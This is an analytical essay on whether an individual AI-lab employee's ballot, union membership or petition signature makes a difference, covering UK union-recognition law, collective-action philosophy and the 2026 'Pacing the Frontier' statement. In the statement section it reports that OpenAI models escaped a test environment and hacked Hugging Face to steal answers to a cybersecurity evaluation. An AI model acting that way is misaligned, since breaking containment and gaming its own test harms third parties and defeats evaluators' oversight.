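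The reform also changes the effect of abstaining. Opponents could once defeat a union by staying at home, because everyone who did not vote yes made the 40 per cent threshold harder to reach. An undecided employee who ignored the ballot was in effect helping the employer. Abstaining now favours neither side, so opponents have a reason to vote. If many of them do, the ballot may be closer than a supporter relying on the old rules would expect.

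A defeat would also have lasting effects, because the CAC cannot accept another application from the same union for substantially the same unit within three years of accepting the first. This raises B, since a deciding yes vote would bring recognition years earlier than another attempt would. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

The employer cannot dilute support by hiring, because new recruits do not enlarge the unit. Within five working days it must give the CAC a list of the workers who were in the unit on the day the application arrived, and it must report anyone who leaves. Supporters who leave before the ballot lose their vote. Liguori, who took part in the union effort, had already resigned in October.

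### What an early membership card adds

The CAC accepts a union's application only if at least 10 per cent of the proposed unit already belong to the union, which means 100 people in a unit of 1,000. Ministers can lower this figure, according to *Trade Union Recognition* by the law firm Thompsons.

An employee who joined early could have been the one who took the unions past 10 per cent. Someone who expected membership to end up anywhere between 50 and 150 would have had about a 1 in 100 chance of being the hundredth member. But a union with 99 members can recruit another before it applies, so one more member at this stage only makes the ballot happen sooner, which is worth much less than winning it.

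Until April 2026 the unions also had to show that a majority of the unit was likely to favour recognition, and they often did this with petitions. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, for example, asked staff throughout the British company to sign and promised that Google would not see their names. The two unions had already taken a case over Google UK to a tribunal, the Central Arbitration Committee, which published its record as *CAC Outcome* in November 2025. A signature could once help decide whether an application went ahead. It now has no legal effect on a new application, although organisers may still use petitions to find out who supports them.

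Membership can matter more later on, because a union that has over half of the unit as members can ask the CAC for recognition without a ballot. In the year to March 2026, unions won recognition this way in 16 cases, while the CAC held 11 ballots. In a unit of 1,000 at DeepMind, the 501st member could therefore make the ballot unnecessary. An employee who does nothing still counts against the union here, because the test is a share of the whole unit. Members usually pay a monthly subscription, whereas voting is free, so some people who would vote yes may never join.

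The choice of union also matters, because a DeepMind employee who joins Prospect adds nothing to the membership that the Communication Workers Union and Unite need for their own application. Prospect signed an agreement in November that lets it recruit in Google's British offices, where the company has more than 7,000 staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) links the deal to a new legal right for unions to enter workplaces, backed by fines of up to £500,000. Google said the arrangement preserved "direct dialogue" with its employees (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

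### From recognition to safety policy

The pivotal-voter model covers only the ballot. Whether recognition would lead to a policy on weapons depends partly on what a recognised union can negotiate.

Management has a sound legal basis for arguing that bargaining is limited to matters such as pay, hours and holidays. *Statutory Recognition* describes the bargaining right that unions can obtain from the CAC as covering exactly those three matters, and adds a right to be consulted about training. Even Unite's petition had "Pay, hours & holidays" at the top.

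These are the subjects on which the law can force Google to negotiate, but employers and unions can voluntarily agree on other terms, even after the statutory process has begun. Stan reports that Prospect hopes recognition would give it a say in how Google introduces AI. The DeepMind organisers made a similar case in an email asking colleagues for support, writing that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

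The employees who spoke to Steinhorn think Google has a reason to agree, because it finds its researchers hard to replace and worries about losing them. They also describe management as "timid" towards the union since Liguori's public resignation, and say the company is preparing to soften its lifelong non-disparagement clause. These are the impressions of people who want the drive to succeed, but if they are right, staff have won a concession before obtaining recognition. That suggests publicity and the fear of departures may do more to change policy than the legal right to bargain.

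Suppose an employee thinks that recognition would raise the chance of a binding right to refuse weapons work from 10 to 15 per cent. If one vote has a 1 in 240 chance of deciding the ballot, its chance of securing the right is 1 in 240 times 5 per cent, or 1 in 4,800. If the right is worth $100,000 to the employee, the vote is worth about $21. An employee who finds management's legal argument more convincing might think that recognition would add only one percentage point, which lowers the chance to 1 in 24,000 and the vote's value to about $4. Either amount may still justify the few minutes it takes to vote, and any benefit to people outside the company would add to it.

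The size of the majority could also matter. Recognition depends on a single threshold, but managers deciding whether to make concessions on military work would probably take more notice of 800 yes votes than of 301. A vote with no chance of deciding the ballot could therefore still put a little more pressure on them, as an extra signature on an open letter does.

Some of the value of winning may lie outside Google. According to Bot Mutiny, the organisers hope that British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example. For an employee who shares that hope, B includes the chance that a win encourages similar drives elsewhere. A narrow defeat could discourage those staff from trying.

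## When a small chance of making the difference is enough

Some employees who want a policy on weapons care less about their own working conditions than about the people those weapons could kill. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan showed how much such concern strengthens the case for voting. They kept the product pB but included in B what the voter's preferred result would do for everyone else.

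Let N be the number of people the result affects, b the average gain to each, and α the weight the voter gives to a stranger's gain compared with their own. B is then about αNb, since the voter's own gain is tiny by comparison. If a tie is plausible, p is roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k depends on how close the race looks. So:

pB ≈ (k/n) × αNb = kαb × (N/n)

A larger electorate lowers p, but a larger country also has more people who stand to gain. In a country of 50 million people, 25 million of whom vote, a voter who thinks support for the better party lies between 40 and 60 per cent has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. If the better party is worth $200 to each citizen, and the voter values a stranger's dollar at 5 cents, B is $500 million and the vote is worth $50. In a country ten times as large, p would be a tenth as large and B ten times as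 large, so the vote would still be worth $50. A voter in the smaller country who counted only their own $200 gain would value the vote at 0.002 cents.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan linked their argument to surveys suggesting that people choose candidates more for the country's good than for their own finances. The argument could be much stronger at an AI company. In the election above, the number of people affected, N, is twice the number of voters, n. If 600 employees vote and the result could affect all 8 billion people alive, N is over 13 million times n. But the average gain b may be tiny, because winning a ballot does not by itself make anyone safer.

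### A worked example

In this example, an employee supports union recognition because it might lead to safer AI. The first number below comes from the ballot calculations for DeepMind, and the others are invented.

1. **Chance of deciding the ballot:** 1 in 240, if 600 colleagues vote and support lies between 40 and 60 per cent.
2. **Chance that success changes company policy:** recognition makes it one percentage point more likely that the company will let outside testers delay a dangerous release.
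3. **Reduction in risk:** the testers would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in a million.
4. **People affected:** the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a 1 in 24 billion chance that this vote prevents the catastrophe. Multiplying that by 8 billion gives an expected one-third of a life saved. If the employee would pay $1,000 to save a stranger's life, the vote is worth about $333 to them, which is a lot for a few minutes' effort.

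Concern for others can also justify much more expensive actions. A policy that cuts the risk by 1 in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, so at $1,000 a life this employee's B is $8 million. That is well above the $1.5 million needed to make the week-long walkout worthwhile, but below the about $28 million that the engineer in the safety-board example would need.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

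| Assumption changed | Low value | Lives saved | High value | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding | 1 in 34,000 (support between 55 and 75%) | 0.002 | 1 in 120 (support between 45 and 55%) | 0.7 |
| Effect on company policy | 0.1 points | 0.03 | 5 points | 1.7 |
| Reduction in risk | 1 in a billion | 0.0003 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 |
| People killed | 80 million | 0.003 | 8 billion | 0.3 |

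A tenfold error in any of the four inputs would change the answer tenfold, but the reduction in risk matters most because its estimate could plausibly be wrong by far more than the others. An employee can learn something about p by talking to colleagues, but there is no track record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much outside testers would reduce the risk. The number of people affected would matter just as much to someone who also counted future generations, because it would have no obvious upper limit.

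### Thresholds and buffers

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether calculations like this one are sound, usually starting from Derek Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) sets them out, the mistakes include ignoring small chances and crediting each participant with an equal share of the total. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each of them with five lives. One of the five could then justify passing up the chance to save somebody else, even though the group did not need a fifth member.

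Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defended the use of expected value with an example about buying chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so each purchase leads, on average, to one more chicken being ordered. Kagan thought that many cases in which one act seems to make no difference have this structure. In general, if every Tth act has an effect of size T, the expected effect of one act is 1, however large T is.

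In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replied that people often know more than Kagan's customer does. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales passed 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could therefore lead to 5,000 more shirts, but the chance of this is far below 1 in 5,000, because sales never come near the tipping point. The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs ordinary changes in demand. Budolfson argued that real supply chains have such buffers at every stage, and that the chance of making a difference depends mainly on how far away the next tipping point is.

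The union ballot supports Budolfson on this point. A 1/n rule would set p at 1 in 600 regardless of what the employee knew about colleagues' views, which is far too high if the union has a reliable lead. The employee therefore can't estimate p just from knowing that a threshold exists.

Julia Nefsky raised a related doubt in 2011, in a passage that Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) quote in *Counting Your Chickens*. She suggested that a factory farm probably produces as much as its space and money allow, and that if one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another client. Similarly, a company can absorb the loss of one engineer by moving somebody from another team.

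However, Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, and that someone who knows only that buffers exist learns little about where the thresholds are. Effects can also be delayed. A rancher whose profits fall may keep the same number of cattle this year but invest in something else next year. The expected effect can also be well below the average effect and still be large enough. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, buying one is wrong even if it adds only about 0.01 of a chicken to production. Similarly, an employee willing to vote for a benefit of $3 would still vote if the $333 estimate were a hundred times too high.

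Isaacs and colleagues start instead from what happens when many people act. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effects of the million purchases must add up to that total, so they average about 0.76 chickens each. A particular purchase can have a much smaller expected effect only if others have a larger one. Unless buyers have reason to think their purchase is unusually ineffective, its expected effect should be close to the average.

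An employee could use the same method if there were good evidence of a larger group's effect. If 200 more participants would raise a campaign's chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, each adds an average of 0.1 percentage points, and an employee with no special information should put p at about 1 in 1,000. Someone who has heard that the board has already decided should use a lower figure. The result is also only as reliable as the estimate of the group's effect. Chicken farmers have responded to demand for decades, but there have been few campaigns at AI companies, and their effects are hard to separate from those of other events.

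Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that if a buffer is large enough to stop one person from making a difference, it may also be large enough to stop everyone who is willing to cooperate. In that case the group should do something else, and there is no conflict between what is sensible for each member and for all of them. For example, if a campaign's 300 likely supporters could not change a company's policy together, the organisers have a weak plan, even if every supporter is willing to take part.

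### Tiny probabilities and uncertain benefits

A 1 in 24 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe may seem too small to act on. Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates the worry. An unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely the man thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Most people conclude that something is wrong with this reasoning.

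One response is to ignore possibilities below some level of probability, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". This would allow a moral theory with absolute prohibitions to permit actions that carry a tiny risk of breaking one. But small chances add up. If 1,000 engineers working on an aircraft each ignore a one in a million chance that their own component will fail and destroy it, the aircraft has about a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed.

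The chance in the ballot example is so small mostly because of the assumption that the testers would reduce the risk by only 1 in a million. Someone who ignores chances that small should see little point in the testers even if the whole workforce could install them tomorrow, so their objection is mainly to the policy rather than to one person voting for it. If the testers would instead cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, an employee's vote would have a 1 in 24 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is not much lower than the 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the national election, and many people think it is reasonable to vote in national elections.

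Doubt about whether the policy would help is harder to answer. Outside testers might catch a dangerous model, but they might also delay a careful company while a careless rival takes the lead. If the employee thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the policy lowers the risk by 1 in a million and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from a third of a life to a fifteenth. At 50 per cent each, the expected benefit is zero, or negative if the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. Larger stakes don't help, because they multiply the possible harm as well. A larger p doesn't help either, because someone who expects a policy to do harm should be especially unwilling to cast the deciding vote for it.

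Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem cluelessness. James Lenman distinguished an act's visible consequences from its invisible ones, which nobody could foresee and which may be far larger. The usual reply, discussed in *The Cluelessness Objection*, is to go by expected value. If there is no reason to think the invisible effects are more likely to be good than bad, they cancel out, and we can judge the act by its visible effects. This works fairly well for saving a child's life, the kind of case *Consequentialism and cluelessness* concentrates on after setting aside work to avert existential risk. It works less well for AI policy, where there are specific arguments that a delay would help and others that it would do harm. These arguments do not cancel automatically, so the employee has to judge which are stronger.

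### Doing one's part

Many people who join a campaign would say that they were doing their part, whether or not their joining affected the outcome. Parfit supported a version of this view in a 1984 chapter, arguing that people can be obliged to do something that helps nobody by itself if it belongs to a group of acts that together do good. In one of his examples, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to notice, but together the pints relieve his thirst.

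Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why people should contribute. It makes no moral difference whether the water already in the cart was poured in by other people or came from the rain. The reason to add another pint is the effect it will have on the men.

The draft also covers cases in which one person can achieve nothing alone. For example, two engineers might be able to stop a project only if both refuse to work on it. If neither loses anything by refusing, refusing cannot make things worse and might make them better, so each should refuse if there is any chance that the other will too. If an engineer who refused alone would lose a bonus without stopping the project, each first needs to predict what the other will do. Parfit noted that the difference between these cases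 is small, because nearly every contribution involves some small sacrifice.

Other philosophers have tried to show that taking part matters in its own right. Christopher Kutz argued that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share authorship of whatever it achieves. Alvin Goldman argued that every vote for the winner is a partial cause of the victory, even when the winner would have won without it. In *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), Chappell discusses Goldman and accepts that such votes are causes, but doubts that this gives anyone a reason to cast one.

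*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) gives an example that supports Chappell's doubt. Two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would make this person a contributor to the rescue, but the hikers would still get three bars, and there seems to be no moral reason to add it.

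Proponents could answer that the quarter expresses solidarity. Nefsky replies that a banner would do that just as well. Similarly, an employee who only wanted to show solidarity with a strike could wear a badge and keep working. An explanation of why people should strike has to refer to something that striking might achieve.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards a result from superfluous ones, and holds that an act can make progress without making a difference by itself, but only while the outcome is still open. If a machine were certain to fill the water cart anyway, nobody's pint would help. An employee's duty to do their part is therefore strongest when the result is in doubt, which is also when p tends to be highest. The two approaches differ when each contribution is too small to matter alone but the total matters a great deal,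 since Nefsky's view still gives each person a reason to contribute.

### What if everyone did the same?

An employee tempted to stay out might ask what would happen if every other supporter did the same. Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* that people reason this way. They asked participants whether it was acceptable for a fisherman to use a powerful new hook on a lake that could withstand a few such hooks but not many. Participants were less willing to allow it when many other people wanted to use the hook than when few did, although one person's fishing would have been harmless either way. Children answered similarly.

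These experiments show how people judge, but not whether their judgments are right. Kagan notes that the test can condemn an act that has no bad results. Parfit warns that it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will actually do. If a strike needs 40 engineers and only five will join, it doesn't help those five that a full turnout would succeed.

The answer also depends on how the employee describes the act. "What if every supporter kept quiet?" is an argument for speaking up. "What if everyone who worried about safety resigned?" may be an argument for staying, since only people who didn't worry about it would be left. The test is most useful for guarding against making unjustified exceptions for oneself. An employee who would like the campaign to succeed and has no more to lose than anyone else should be able to say why colleagues ought to bear the burden instead.

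### One's own choice as evidence

Employees with similar values who read the same news may well reach similar decisions, so one who decides to vote has some evidence that others like them will too. Suppose a union supporter thinks 200 colleagues are in much the same position, and deciding to vote leads the supporter to expect 52 per cent of them to turn out instead of 50. That adds four expected yes votes, or five with the supporter's own. In the ballot example, five extra votes raise the union's chance of winning by about 1 in 48, compared with 1 in 240 for a single vote.

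George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people think like this in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984). Students imagined that they supported one of two equally popular parties in a fictional country. One group read that voters loyal to neither party would decide the election. A second group read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. Both groups were told to expect a margin of hundreds of thousands of votes, so a single vote was equally powerless in either case. Yet the second group was more willing to vote, and its members thought their party was more likely to win if they themselves voted than if they abstained. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. The students only imagined voting, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of how many would turn out.

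Whether it is an illusion depends on a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the strongest evidence of a good outcome, and could count all five votes. Causal decision theorists recommend the act with the best effects, and count only the employee's own vote. On their view, the other four colleagues will vote or abstain for their own reasons, so the employee's vote may be evidence of what they will do but does not affect it.

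The evidential argument is more persuasive when the correlation is very strong. Two copies of the same computer program, given the same inputs, will make the same choice, so it would be odd for one to choose on the assumption that the other will choose differently. Colleagues are much less alike. Many evidential theorists also accept that people who have noticed their own inclination to vote already have most of the evidence about their colleagues before they decide. Voting then adds little evidence, and the figure of four extra votes may be far too high.

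Andrew Chignell, whose work Isaacs and colleagues cite, gives this evidence a more modest role. In his view, people who avoid meat gain some evidence that others may do so too, which allows them to hope that fewer animals will suffer. Similarly, an employee could be encouraged by their own decision to vote and still count it as a single vote. If colleagues see the decision and change their minds because of it, causal decision theorists will count their votes too, because the employee helped cause them.

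## What one more signature adds to a petition

The law sets how many votes win a union ballot, but no number of signatures obliges anyone to act on a petition. A signature matters only if it changes what a manager or official believes about the staff, such as what they know, how strongly they feel or whether they might leave. Economists therefore treat petitions as signals, which are actions from which an observer infers something they cannot see directly.

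### Whose signatures carry information

Before writing about the East German protests, Lohmann modeled this in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). In the model, a leader has to choose between keeping a policy and changing it. The right choice depends on facts the leader doesn't know, but each citizen has a little private evidence about them. Citizens decide whether to take an action that has a personal downside, such as signing or marching, and the leader sees how many do.

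Some citizens want the change whatever the evidence, so they act regardless. Lohmann calls this manipulative action. Others act only if their own evidence favours the change, which makes their action informative. The leader knows roughly how many people would act regardless, subtracts that number from the total who acted, and changes the policy if enough remain.

To see how one signature can tip the decision, suppose a manager is considering whether to delay the release of an AI model. Ten employees oppose every release and always sign the petition. Another 20 engineers have each run a different test, and sign the petition only if they find a warning sign. Each test has a 60 per cent chance of producing a warning sign if the model is dangerous, and a 20 per cent chance if it is safe. The manager starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and will delay the release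 if danger comes to seem more likely than not.

Each engineer's signature triples the odds that the model is dangerous, because a warning sign is three times as likely if it is. Each engineer who doesn't sign halves those odds. If the petition has 17 names, seven of them belong to engineers, and the manager should conclude that there is a 21 per cent chance the model is dangerous. One more engineer's signature raises that chance to 62 per cent, so the manager delays the release.

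An engineer who has found a warning sign thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. This engineer's signature decides the outcome if exactly seven of the other 19 sign, which has a probability of about 1 in 35. Signing has a 1.8 per cent chance of causing a needed delay and a 1.1 per cent chance of causing an unnecessary one. For an engineer who found nothing, those chances are 0.8 and 3.0 per cent. That engineer should not sign unless releasing a dangerous model would be nearly four times as bad as delaying a safe one.

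With 200 engineers instead of 20, the manager would delay the release if at least 78 signed. About 120 would sign if the model were dangerous and about 40 if it were safe, so the total would hardly ever be close to 78. The manager would almost always make the right decision, and one signature would almost never change it. A petition can therefore be very informative even though each signature has a tiny p.

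Lohmann also showed that a leader can make the wrong decision even when the citizens together have enough evidence. In the example, the ten committed opponents may have run tests too, but the manager can't learn the results from signatures they would have given anyway. If signing has personal downsides, engineers who don't much care about the release will keep quiet even if they find a warning sign.

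### When signatures convey nothing

In *Public Protests and Policy Making* (2017), Marco Battaglini found that a petition conveys no information, however many people could sign it, if each citizen's evidence is too weak compared with their disagreement with the policymaker.

Suppose an official would restrict AI development only if at least 60 per cent sure that it was dangerous, while employees would want restrictions at 40 per cent. Employees risk nothing by signing, and the official takes each signature to mean that the signer has seen worrying evidence. One employee has seen only reassuring evidence. That employee's signature matters only if it takes the official just past 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. But the official would then be mistaking one piece of reassuring evidence for worrying evidence.

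If each piece of evidence changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, correcting the mistake means dividing the odds by 1.2 twice. That leaves the chance of danger at 51 per cent, still high enough that the employee wants restrictions and signs despite the reassuring evidence. Everyone else reasons the same way and signs, so the official learns nothing from the list. If each piece of evidence instead doubles or halves the odds, the corrected chance is 27 per cent. The employee then prefers not to sign, and other people's signatures become believable. In this example, the employee's choice changes at a factor of 1.5.

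Battaglini found that people can sometimes overcome the problem by pooling their evidence before deciding whether to sign. In later experiments with Rebecca Morton and Eleonora Patacchini, the policymaker made better choices when people shared information within groups. A safety team that compares its test results before signing may therefore tell an official more than the same number of people who have never spoken.

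These models help explain a dispute about the motives of AI employees. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, reports signing the statement because of agreement with it, and rejects the suggestion that signers want to hype their products or shape regulation to benefit their companies. O'Callahan knows some of the other signers and believes they are sincere. But an official could accept that they are sincere and still learn little from their signatures, because sincere people who made up their minds years ago would have signed whatever the latest evidence showed.

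### Shared causes and costly signatures

An official who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of serious danger asks ten researchers to sign a warning, and all ten do. Suppose each signed because a separate experiment gave an alarming result, which had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the danger is real and 40 per cent if it is not. Each signature then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together they raise the official's estimate to about 94 per cent. If all ten signed because they had read the same report of one such experiment, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent, because the signatures after the first add no evidence about the danger.

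Most petitions fall in between. Under a standard statistical formula, n equally correlated signals are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. If ρ is 0.1, 100 signatures are worth about 9.2 independent ones and 1,000 are worth about 9.9, so the last 900 together add less than one.

A signature is also stronger evidence of danger when signing could harm the signer's career. Suppose that 90 per cent of researchers would sign a risk-free petition if the danger were real, and 60 per cent would sign even if it were not, perhaps to please a manager. One signature would then raise the official's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20 to 27 per cent. If signing might lose them a promotion, perhaps only 30 per cent would sign if the danger were real and 3 per cent if it were not. One signature would then raise the estimate from 20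 to 71 per cent.

The risk of signing also changes how much the official can learn from someone who doesn't sign. One researcher's refusal should lower the estimate from 20 to 6 per cent if signing carries no risk, but only to 15 per cent if signing is risky, because most worried people would then refuse too.

### Pacing the Frontier

Many of the AI employees who published a statement on 28 July 2026 had little to lose by signing it, and the same event had recently alarmed a large number of them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was using to evaluate them.

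The concern behind the statement predated the breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause, after disclosing that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code.

The full text on the campaign's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is three short paragraphs and a request. The signers say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. They write that companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems it produces. Society may need a way to buy time, they argue, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support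 an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the campaign, according to Notebookcheck. It had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total was 1,224 the next day and 1,293 on 30 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August, about 86 per cent of whom had signed on the first day.

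*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening, contains 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Readers have to trust the organisers that the anonymous signers work where the list says they do. The organisers did know the identity of at least one person whose real name they left out. An OpenAI employee known online as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, signed under a real name, and the organisers replaced it with the pseudonym.

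Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages, which Mowshowitz reproduces, are rough. LinkedIn headcounts can include people who have left a company, and they miss employees who never joined the site. Trask counted signers by searching the page for each company's name. Google's figure is the least reliable because the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, while the staff total is about the size of DeepMind alone. Google has well over 150,000 employees, so the share of all its staff who signed is closer to 0.1 per cent.

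The estimates also count salespeople and recruiters alongside researchers. The share of people working on frontier models who signed would be a better measure of expert opinion, but nobody has published a reliable figure. Mowshowitz thinks senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

### Senior names and company endorsement

The list began with people who run AI research, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These people see results that most employees don't, so their signatures may be especially informative. Their signatures also reassure junior staff that signing is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, which further lowered the risk for later signers.

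This support lowers c in the participation condition, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Anthropic employees who sign are agreeing publicly with their chief executive, and some might do so just to fit in. The other 90 per cent did not necessarily disagree. Some may not have heard about the statement in time, and others may have thought Amodei's name made theirs unnecessary.

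At Meta, signing could mean disagreeing with the chief executive. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving many people access to "personal superintelligence" would protect against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Sixty-two Meta employees were on the early list. A signature from one of them is probably stronger evidence of the signer's own views than one from an Anthropic employee, although Meta's chief scientist had made it somewhat safer for them to sign.

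Lohmann's model also suggests that officials should pay most attention to unexpected signatures. Amodei had supported AI regulation for years, so his signature probably surprised few officials. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also acknowledges that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it. By contrast, viemccoy, the OpenAI employee who opposes stopping AI development, called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable, and expected some followers to object. A signature from someone who usually refuses to sign such letters gives a reader more reason to think that something has changed.

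Agreement between rivals may be informative for a similar reason. If only Anthropic's staff had signed, an official might have suspected that a slowdown would help Anthropic. That suspicion is less plausible when its competitors' employees sign too, though all the companies might still benefit from rules that keep out smaller firms.

Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori were on the early list, and both resigned that autumn. When they signed, nobody reading the list could have told them apart from colleagues who would do nothing further.

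### Strong wording or many names

People who disagreed about slowing down could sign the same text because it was worded cautiously. Mowshowitz thinks three choices were especially good: asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, writing of "pacing" AI development instead of pausing it, and not spelling out how bad the worst outcomes could be. He would have gone further, but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that no other text could have said more without losing support.

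Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the statement as progress but criticised it clause by clause. He compared its opening to bridge engineers promising better commutes while disagreeing about whether the bridge will collapse. He argued that the phrase "address emerging risks" is ambiguous because readers may think of today's security failures while some signers mean machines that replace humanity. He would have preferred a plain statement that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees that this version is better but defends the ambiguity as deliberate.

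Cautious wording can make each signature weaker evidence of danger. Suppose 50 per cent of a company's researchers would sign a mild text if the danger were real and 40 per cent would sign it if it were not. Each signature then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.25, and ten independent signatures multiply them by about 9. Now suppose 10 per cent would sign a blunt text if the danger were real and 2 per cent if it were not. Each signature then multiplies the odds by 5, so two independent signatures multiply them by 25, more than ten signatures on the mild text would.

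But besides how likely the danger is, officials need to know whether a policy has enough support to survive criticism, and a long list of signatures helps them judge that. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that credible public statements give officials cover to act. Another reader doubted that this petition would work, arguing that staff can pressure their own managers but the US government does not depend on them in the same way, and that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence.

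Signers can also learn about each other from the list. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need a way to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A mildly worded petition is less useful for this purpose, because a signer who would support a slowdown tomorrow cannot tell which others would too.

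Four days before the launch, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies made an opposing case in a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison quotes their argument that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. A system for pacing AI would be hard to apply to models that anyone can modify. OpenAI, which also endorsed Pacing the Frontier, later signed the letter, and Axios describes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to be on both sides of the debate.

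Others objected that China would not cooperate, or that the United States should just try to win the race. O'Callahan replied that China has the same interest in keeping control of AI, that any agreement would need verification, and that nobody has explained what winning would mean. These replies make a stronger case for preparing for a slowdown than for expecting one to succeed, which fits the statement's modest request.

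### What followed the statement

The day after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. The government was therefore hearing the same message directly from a chief executive. His involvement also makes it harder to see the statement as staff pressuring reluctant managers.

The clearest response came from outside government. After the statement appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent most of a week drafting proposals for American regulation, which they published on 5 August in *How to pace the US frontier*. They recommended starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later.

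In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws called on companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote of the need to "pace the frontier" and cited reports of AI agents hacking companies, but did not mention the employees' statement. They appealed to companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, whereas the employees had asked the government to help because companies could not slow down alone.

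Amodei went further than the statement that month by calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, other major developers backed the call, but policymakers had mixed reactions. Anthropic also published figures on how much of its research AI carries out, and announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

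In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the data from Anthropic that such limits would require, along with some drawbacks of the measure. Both had signed in July. Their exchange is close to what Schulman had hoped for, since companies had begun designing a mechanism without waiting for the government.

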